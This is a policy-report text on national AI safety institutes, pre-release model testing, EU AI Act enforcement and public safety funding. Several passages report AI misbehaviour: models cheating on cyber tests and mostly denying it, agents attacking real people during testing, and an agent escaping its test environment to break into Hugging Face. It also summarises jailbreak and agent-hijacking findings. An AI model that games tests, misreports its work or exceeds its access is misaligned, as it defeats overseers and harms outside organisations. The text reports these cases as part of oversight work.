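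The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, had a wider effect. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The statement mentioned the institutes that some of them had created or were planning. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, France followed in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025.

Canada's decision to fund an AI safety institute was separate from the Seoul summit, since the government announced the C$50 million six weeks earlier. The announcement still came five months after the Bletchley summit. The money was part of a budget package, not the Pan-Canadian strategy that CIFAR runs.

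India best supports the view that strategies built the institutes. In March 2024, its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme for computing, data, skills and start-ups that included a part devoted to "safe and trusted" AI. India's institute grew out of that part. Australia supports the view only partly, because the government announced its institute a week before publishing the national AI plan that included it.

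China's 2017 plan called for AI security assessment and control capabilities by 2025, and the association appeared in February of that year. Its members had already been doing their research for years, and the timing fits the Paris AI summit, held the same month, at least as well as it fits the plan. An official could still present the association as meeting the 2025 deadline.

Most of the institutes would probably exist even if their governments had never written a national AI strategy. Sunak could have hired a team of testers without Britain's 2021 strategy. The summits deserve more credit, since a government that attends one usually wants something to announce, but they may only have sped up decisions that ChatGPT had already made likely. Britain's taskforce, for example, was at work months before the Bletchley summit.

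The strategies helped in less direct ways. Canada had funded AI researchers for years, so its institute had experts it could fund or consult. Inria was already a large centre of French AI research, and Singapore gave an existing university centre a new role. Strategies have also funded institutes they did not create, as in Canada in 2026. They deserve credit for some of the institutes' foundations and later growth, but not for the original decision to test advanced models.

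### How testers examine an unreleased model

The American centre makes agreements with AI developers to test their models before release. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements also cover testing after release and joint research.

The company then gives the testers access to a model that the public cannot use yet. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers also need the version with full safeguards to find out whether an ordinary user could get the same help from it. The American agreements allow testing in classified settings, and staff from several agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

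Much of the testing is automated. Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, combines a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a scorer that marks which attempts succeeded. In a hacking test, for example, the model might work through a practice network and try to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers can run the same tasks hundreds of times and compare the results with those of earlier models. Several other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, including some in the United States, so a small institute doesn't have to write its own software.

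Testing safeguards takes more improvisation. A New York Times reporter visited the British institute in May 2026 and watched four experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They phrased the request in various ways and, when the chatbot refused, used their own algorithm, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If the experts succeed, the developer learns about a weakness before a malicious user finds it.

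A model that can answer difficult questions about biology may still add little to what a person could learn from a textbook. Testers therefore also want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Uplift studies are expensive because they need human volunteers. In November 2026 the American centre published draft guidance on these studies and asked for comments by February 2027, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI.

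Chemistry tests have the same difficulty, since knowledge that helps a manufacturer may also help a poisoner. Scale AI published a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with the American centre. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

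A model can also score well on a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five leading models the British institute tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. An institute that looks only at the final score could therefore overestimate a model's hacking ability and miss the cheating, which may be a more useful warning about how the model will behave at work.

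Testing can be dangerous. In August 2026, the British institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most work by the start of October. Until then, public discussion of what institutes need had mostly been about staff, chips and access, but they also need a secure place to run the tests.

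### What the testers found and what developers fixed

The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, assessing their abilities in biology, hacking and software development. American testers also tried to bypass Claude's safeguards with publicly known methods and succeeded in most cases. The institutes published a joint report on each model in late 2024, but only after its release, so customers could not use the reports when deciding whether to adopt the models at launch.

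Testing has increased since then. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased advanced models. In December 2025 the British institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 models. The models completed about half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

The same British report has the best public evidence on safeguards. In every system they examined, testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's refusals across many harmful requests. But finding one had become much harder for some models. Experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

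That improvement is consistent with testing making models safer, but it does not show how much the institute contributed. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own safety teams and had strong commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. Specific faults that the institutes found and developers then fixed are better evidence.

OpenAI described several such cases in September 2025. The American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents could have taken over a user's session and impersonated that person on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to changes.

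Anthropic published a similar account that month. The two institutes had found ways around its safeguards, including a universal jailbreak too subtle for a simple patch, so the company restructured part of its defences.

These are good examples because they include specific faults and repairs, but they come from the companies, which chose what to publish and gained some credit for cooperating. There is much less public evidence on whether the repairs kept working, and almost none on faults that developers chose not to fix. An institute could settle the second point by publishing each year how many serious faults it had reported and how many remained unfixed, without describing them.

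Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and they call it highly effective. The record supports their claim about finding vulnerabilities, but it cannot show how many attacks the fixes prevented.

### New names in London and Washington

Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, after changes of power. Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry.

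The institute lost less in the change than its new name suggested. It had always spent much of its effort on cyber and biological risks, and it kept its leaders, its testing agreements and its research on keeping advanced systems under control. People worried about biased hiring software lost a possible ally in government, although the institute was never a regulator and could not have helped them much.

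The government now also presents the institute as a way to support the economy. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes AI as central to the UK's plan for growth and says security risks must be addressed "to build public trust and ensure safe adoption". Canada's 2026 strategy makes the same argument. The argument could become difficult to maintain if testers find a fault serious enough to justify telling businesses to stop using a popular product.

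The United States changed course more sharply. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office in January 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the center's focus on evaluating models and finding security weaknesses, and urged lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority.

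The centre still tests models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it must now also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These duties can conflict, because a report of a serious fault in an American model could help a foreign regulator argue for stricter rules.

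The centre must also examine foreign adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, censorship or hidden malicious behaviour. Its best-known publications since the renaming have been about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Such results are useful to anyone choosing a model, but in November 2026 the centre's page featured only an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and no matching assessment of an American model.

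### Turnover, silence and a second tester

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the American centre and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has also been acting director since then. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre was soon renamed for the second time.

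In August members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. ABC News also cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

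Both predictions are plausible, but the first is harder to dismiss because the centre no longer publishes its test results. If it did, outsiders could check them for signs of political pressure. The centre still publishes guidance, such as the November draft on uplift and a document on preparing for incidents during training and testing. This guidance helps other testers but does not show what the centre found.

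The United States has since gained a second tester, the National Security Agency (NSA). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the agency a leading part in a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. Participating developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with selected partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order explicitly states that it gives no authority to create a licensing or approval requirement.

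The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this design because the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a high-risk model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The article proposes that research centres already under contract to the Defense Department check the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for selecting partners. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. However, an extra check would take time, which matters when a company has lent a model for only 30 days.

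American safety capacity may therefore have grown in 2026 even as the body created to provide it lost leaders and stopped publishing. The NSA has far more money, computing power and hacking expertise than a $10 million centre. But its process covers cyber abilities, not how useful a model would be to someone planning a biological attack. A classified test can also protect government systems very well and still give a hospital or a foreign government no information about a model it plans to use.

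### Testing together

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India were not founding members.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise, a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They found that small differences in method could change the results. One institute might give a model more attempts, for example, or phrase the instructions differently. Without a common method, two governments could examine the same model and reach different conclusions about its safety.

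In a second exercise, members tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check the answers because automatic scoring was unreliable. A small institute can do this work better than a large one if its staff speak the language. A third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, covering leaks of private information, fraud and cybersecurity.

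In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. They dropped the word "safety", as the American and British institutes had done earlier that year. The new name also fits the joint exercises, which had mostly been about how to measure AI systems consistently.

The British institute has also formed its own partnerships, including an agreement with Australia's new institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. Such ties can spread skills quickly, but they do much less to widen access to unreleased models. The joint exercises relied largely on models that members could obtain without special permission, and a company that shares an unreleased model with the British institute has not agreed to share it with other countries, such as Kenya.

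### Seventeen days without new models

A White House request reported in September 2026 showed how easily the British institute could lose access to new models. By July, the Trump administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the reason was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

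Anthropic did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it released only to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to the institute. For about a week, the institute could not count on receiving new American models, and its own highest-risk cyber tests were still on hold.

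The administration reversed its request after 17 days, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That is a long time in pre-release testing, for which a company may allow only a few weeks.

Critics of voluntary access had warned for years that a company could shut out a tester whose findings it disliked. Testers who know this may be tempted to soften a report or keep a fault private for too long. The AI Security Institute's leaders also come largely from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the institute. None of this proves that anyone has held back, and it would be hard to find people who can break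 an advanced model but have never worked with those who build them.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that the institute would have had no access if it had waited for a law. Three years after Bletchley, Britain still has no statute requiring developers to share models. In that time the testers have seen dozens of models and got faults fixed. A company that cooperates willingly may also give more than a law would demand, such as a version with its safeguards removed or direct contact with its engineers, while a company under compulsion can provide only the minimum and deal with the institute through lawyers.

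This reply is convincing for 2023, when no government knew enough to write a good testing law. It is weaker now, because the institute has shown what kind of access testers need. Parliament could require a minimum level of access and leave companies free to offer more. There is a precedent in the EU, which has already given its AI Office legal powers over the makers of general-purpose models.

The September dispute does not fit either argument very well. The companies had been cooperating until another government asked them to stop. A British law might have helped by giving them a legal duty to cite, but it could also have left them facing conflicting demands from two governments. A law that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. The power to compel cooperation is most useful to the country where the developers are based,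 and the United States has chosen to keep its testing voluntary.

The Trump administration has been more willing to demand information. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But these reports come after something has gone wrong, so they cannot replace testing before release.

The British institute has not asked for powers of its own. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph reported the reversal, it offered to help companies develop better practices for making advanced AI and wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It argued that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. If so, even reliable access a few weeks before release would come too late to catch some dangers, and testers would need access inside a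 company during training, which is much more to ask of a voluntary partner.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute depend less on early access to models. It could help private testing firms meet a recognised standard and be certified by an accreditation body, and it could do more research on verifying what AI companies do and tracing the actions of AI agents. Very little of this work would need permission from the US government or San Francisco's AI companies. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate and that its technical staff could easily become overstretched. A certified firm would also need access to the models it tested, and would have less influence than a government when asking for it.

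## Regulators and other oversight bodies: powers, staff and readiness

When the White House asked AI companies to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute in September 2026, the institute had no law it could use to require access. The European Union has such a law, and since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents and access from companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and run many products. The office's safety team had about forty people when these powers began.

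### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides enforcement between the European Commission and the member states. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems built for particular uses (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026).

Under the EU's AI Act, makers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Because the Act treats the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", their makers must also evaluate them and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these dangers.

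The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could penalise companies for breaching them. During that year the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies, and it still prefers to start with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If the dialogues fail, the office can formally request information. A company that doesn't answer receives a second request and then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

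The office can also require access to a model and evaluate it, order the company to reduce a risk, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

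No AI safety institute has powers like these. To use them, the AI Office needs staff who understand a fault well enough to defend their findings against the company's engineers and lawyers.

### About forty people

A Commission official put the AI Office's staff at 145 in July 2026, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The same week, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

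The differences between these counts are too small to matter much. The total of 145 is more misleading, because half of those people work in the office's four other teams.

The AI Office has extensive powers but well under half as many people to evaluate models as Britain's institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and no legal powers. Its evaluators also have to prepare questions, read the replies and help build cases that would stand up in court. The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser and can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Most of the panel's members work at universities, so they can advise on a difficult test but are unlikely to spend months running one.

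The think tank Pour Demain judged the EU AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its enforcement work, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would grow from 72 people to 110.

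Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Her advice seems right, because 38 specialists are enough to put six people on each of six companies and follow their work closely, but not to do the same for every company that makes a general-purpose model.

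### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and also required some developers of the most advanced models to explain their security.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevent people, or an AI system, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The answers could also help other testers, because developers will now have to tell a regulator in writing how much access they give outsiders, even if it is only two days with a new model.

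A harder case followed in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations during the summer. One OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. An institute working under a voluntary agreement could not have required the companies to provide more.

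Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a product is on the market. If they are right, the EU's powers are weakest at the stage when the British institute believes many risks now appear. In the Commission's favour, companies must notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Act does apply to some of what happens before release. The Act also requires makers of these models to keep them secure. The answer may depend on whether the model was already on sale in some form when its agent escaped.

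The European Commission convened the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page. Up to then, the only reported enforcement was questions to companies. That is reasonable after ten weeks, and a regulator that fined companies before reading their answers would probably lose in court. But there had still been no public test of the office's access power, which would show whether it can evaluate an advanced model against its maker's wishes.

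The office also has political reasons to hesitate, because most of the companies whose models pose systemic risk are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

### A timetable that moved

The EU changed the AI Act's deadlines shortly before many of them fell due. The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July. The amendments mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are used in areas such as hiring, education, policing and medical devices.

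| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office's enforcement powers; most rules on telling people about AI and labelling its output |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for older systems; ban on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images |
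| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

Companies had asked for more time partly because the technical standards were unfinished, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that many still are. Inspectors can't easily check a medical device against an unwritten standard. But the delay also removes some of the pressure on governments to hire inspectors, and a finance ministry looking for savings may well decide that the posts can wait until 2027.

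Under the amendments, the AI Office now also supervises certain AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It gained these duties six days before its enforcement powers began.

### Nine countries out of twenty-seven

Each EU member state had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale. Market surveillance authorities can obtain a company's documents, training data and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

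*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most EU countries were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine had named both authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the EU AI Act. Twelve had named one or had a law or announcement pending. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

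The nine were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Germany, France and Poland were still passing their laws. Spain had set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the Act existed, but had not yet chosen its notifying authority.

The Commission's own list is less complete and is a poor measure of progress. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 it contained contact points for only eight countries. A version with eight names leaves out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, all of which had appointed authorities by June. It also includes three contact points whose appointments were still pending and which had no final legal mandate.

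Neither source shows how many people the authorities employ. The Act requires governments to give them adequate technical, financial and human resources, but doesn't quantify "adequate". Countries have also assigned the authorities' roles very differently. Cyprus gave all the roles to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies.

Existing bodies have knowledge that a new AI agency would take years to build. A medicines agency, for example, already knows how hospitals work and has inspectors who can examine a device. But a government can also add AI to an agency's duties by decree without hiring anyone, so the number of authorities it names is not a measure of how many AI specialists they employ.

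All 27 countries had identified the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, such as ombudsmen and data protection offices. They did much better at this than at naming the other authorities, probably because it mostly meant listing organisations that already existed and had related duties. A complete list is therefore weak evidence of capacity.

Despite the postponement, national authorities have shared responsibility since August 2026 for enforcing the Act's disclosure rules and its bans, which cover systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. A country that still had no authority by then had nobody to enforce its share of these rules.

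### Fifteen posts requested, none granted

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, told the Senate that it needed 15 more posts in 2026 to carry out its work under the AI Act, but the government's budget proposal gave it none. Sénat's *L'essentiel sur… le projet de loi de finances pour 2026* (2025) warned that limited resources at the CNIL and Arcom, the media regulator, could hamper the regulation of AI. Michel Masset, the senator who examined the budget, proposed adding 10 posts.

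The CNIL has just under 300 staff, so 15 more posts would have increased its workforce by about 5 percent. At an assumed cost of €100,000 each, they would have added €1.5 million a year to a budget of €31.2 million. The proposal raised that budget by 3.1 percent, but the Senate attributes the growth across this group of regulators mainly to automatic increases in staff costs.

Arcom expected to supervise deepfakes and some systems that interact with the public. Its proposed budget rose by 1.25 percent, to €50.5 million. Regulators nearly always ask for more than they get, and the CNIL may have been able to move some staff to AI from other work. It would then have had less time for privacy complaints, so France's oversight capacity would have grown by less than the number of people assigned to AI.

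EUROSAI's parallel audit found a similar gap across Europe. All nine countries that answered the question had a body responsible for overseeing AI regulation, but only five of the ten that answered a separate question had published guidelines on AI in government. In the other five, an official deciding whether a welfare office may use a scoring system had no dedicated guidance to consult.

Countries with guidelines did not always provide for checking compliance. Six of eight countries had rules or guidance on bias, discrimination and privacy, but only two of nine required developers to test public systems for bias before deployment. Testing for bias takes more resources than issuing guidance because it requires data, a method and somebody to judge the result.

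Six of ten countries told the auditors that they had begun writing further guidelines in connection with the AI Act. Of the six countries that described the Act's challenges, one reported difficulty hiring specialists, who expected higher pay than the state could offer. A government that is legally required to employ experts but keeps its ordinary pay scales may advertise posts for years without filling them.

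### Lawmaking in Asia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI, and it sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and lending and safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations.

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large AI company spends more than that to employ one engineer for two months, so a correction order or bad publicity may matter more. The government opened its AI safety institute more than a year before the Act took effect, but the Act gives the institute a basis in law, which should make it harder to abolish.

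Japan's 2025 AI law created a headquarters of ministers under the prime minister and made the government responsible for a national AI plan. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can give companies guidance. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law contains no fines. This approach may work in Japan, where companies often follow official guidance, and it avoids a long fight over definitions. But officials have little leverage over a foreign developer that refuses to cooperate.

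China has relied on a series of narrower rules. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file the services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

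This is compulsory model evaluation on a scale that no voluntary institute has attempted, but much of it tests for political content. The first category of risk in the standard is material that violates "core socialist values", and a model that refuses to discuss a protest could pass even if it gives a hacker useful help. The whole system would count as safety capacity under a broad definition, but a narrow one would cover only the parts that deal with dangerous abilities and faults, which seem to be a much smaller share.

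Enforcement is more visible in China than elsewhere. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the regulator acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and software agents. The total does not separate dangerous systems from unregistered ones or show how many technical staff took part.

The 2017 plan from China's State Council called for an initial set of AI laws by 2025. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Standards that applied during development would go beyond the current filing system, which mainly covers services about to be released to the public.

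### Old regulators with new work

Britain has no general AI law. In 2023 its government decided to leave AI to existing regulators, each within its own field, and in February 2024 it gave them £10 million to build their skills and tools. The Information Commissioner's Office deals with personal data, Ofcom with online safety, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency with medical devices.

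These regulators can impose heavy penalties. Ofcom can fine an online platform up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, more than three times the percentage in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot. The European Commission opened a case over Grok that month under its online platform law, the Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. At that point, the AI Office's enforcement powers were still seven months away. An older law with an experienced regulator can therefore be quicker to enforce than a new AI law.

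Britain's reliance on existing regulators works best when the harm fits a law they already enforce. Ofcom can act on illegal images because a platform distributes them. No British regulator is responsible for testing whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon. The AI Security Institute does that by agreement with developers.

The United States also relies mainly on existing regulators at the federal level. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, announced five cases over deceptive AI claims and uses in September 2024. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. Another was against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. In December 2025, after a change of leadership, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. The agency had become less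 willing to use its powers, although those powers and most of its staff had not changed.

Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state learns more about the companies' own testing, but the law doesn't require it to employ anyone to repeat the tests.

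| Place | Main enforcer | Highest penalty | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Formal requests since August 2026 |
| South Korea | Science ministry | 30 million won | No fines planned for the first year |
| Japan | Ministries under the AI headquarters | None | Guidance and investigation |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Fines under other laws; suspension of a service | Filings; action against more than 3,500 products in 2025 |
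| UK | Existing regulators | 10% of revenue for online safety | Investigation of X over Grok |
| US | FTC and states | $1 million per violation in California | Consumer-protection cases |

### From a legal duty to a filled post

Supporters of AI laws argue that they build capacity where strategies did not, because a government can ignore its own strategy but not a legal duty. Their best example is the AI Office. The Commission justified its request for 38 more posts by citing the office's new enforcement tasks, which supported the request more strongly than anything in the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI could have. The Commission can also open an infringement procedure, a legal action that may end in court, against any member state that fails to name an authority. No such action was possible against Hungary when its ethics centre produced nothing.

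Even so, Britain assembled the largest known team of government model testers without a law, while France's CNIL got no new posts even with a law approaching. On this evidence, laws reliably create powers but add staff much less reliably.

Laws may still matter more over time. A minister can close a team created without legislation, or let its budget shrink, while a regulator with statutory duties can at least point to the work it is failing to do. The CNIL did this when it warned the Senate that it was short of staff. The warning did not get the posts into the government's proposal, but it gave legislators a specific shortage of 15 people that they could vote to correct, rather than a vague worry about enforcement.

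The AI Act would do more to increase staffing at national authorities if it were easier to tell when a country had failed to give its authority adequate resources. The European Commission can quickly check whether a government has named an authority. To show that the authority's resources are inadequate, it would have to decide how many engineers a country of 10 million people needs, for example, and defend that number to a government that prefers a smaller one. When enforcement of the Act began, the Commission acknowledged that the Act's success would depend partly on whether national authorities were "adequately resourced". Publishing the number of technical posts at each authority, and how many are filled, would give the Commission initial evidence for judging this.

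## Publicly funded safety research: grants, papers and researchers

AI safety institutes and regulators need people who understand how AI systems fail. Many of these people train in universities, where governments pay for much of the research. Since 2023 several governments have set up grants specifically for AI safety, while others have funded it under labels such as "trusted" or "trustworthy" AI.

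| Programme | Run or funded by | Money | Start | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute and partners | £27m, partly private | July 2025 | 60 |
| Challenge Fund | UK AI Security Institute | £5m | March 2025 | Up to £200,000 each |
| Systemic Safety Grants | UK AI Security Institute | £4m in the first phase | 2024 | 20 |
| Canadian safety research programme | CIFAR | C$27m | November 2024 | 24 by March 2026 |
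| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US National Science Foundation | $20m, partly private | 2023 | First awards worth $10.9m |
| ELSA | EU's Horizon Europe programme | About €7.5m | 2022 | One research network |
| Confiance.ai | French government and industry | About €45m | 2021 | One four-year programme |
| Digital Trust Centre | Singapore | S$50m | 2022 | One centre |
| Trusted AI research area | Japan Science and Technology Agency | Varies by team | 2020 | Several teams |

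### Sixty projects from eight hundred applications

The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It began with £15.9 million, according to the Government of Canada (2025), one of its funders. By February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Many of the applications it rejected before the shortlist may have been weak, but it also turned down 41 shortlisted projects, so a larger fund could probably have paid for more good research.

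OpenAI gave £5.6 million, so at least a fifth of the money is private. Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders also contributed. The companies are therefore helping to pay for research on controlling their own products. Outside reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, which limits the companies' influence over who gets a grant.

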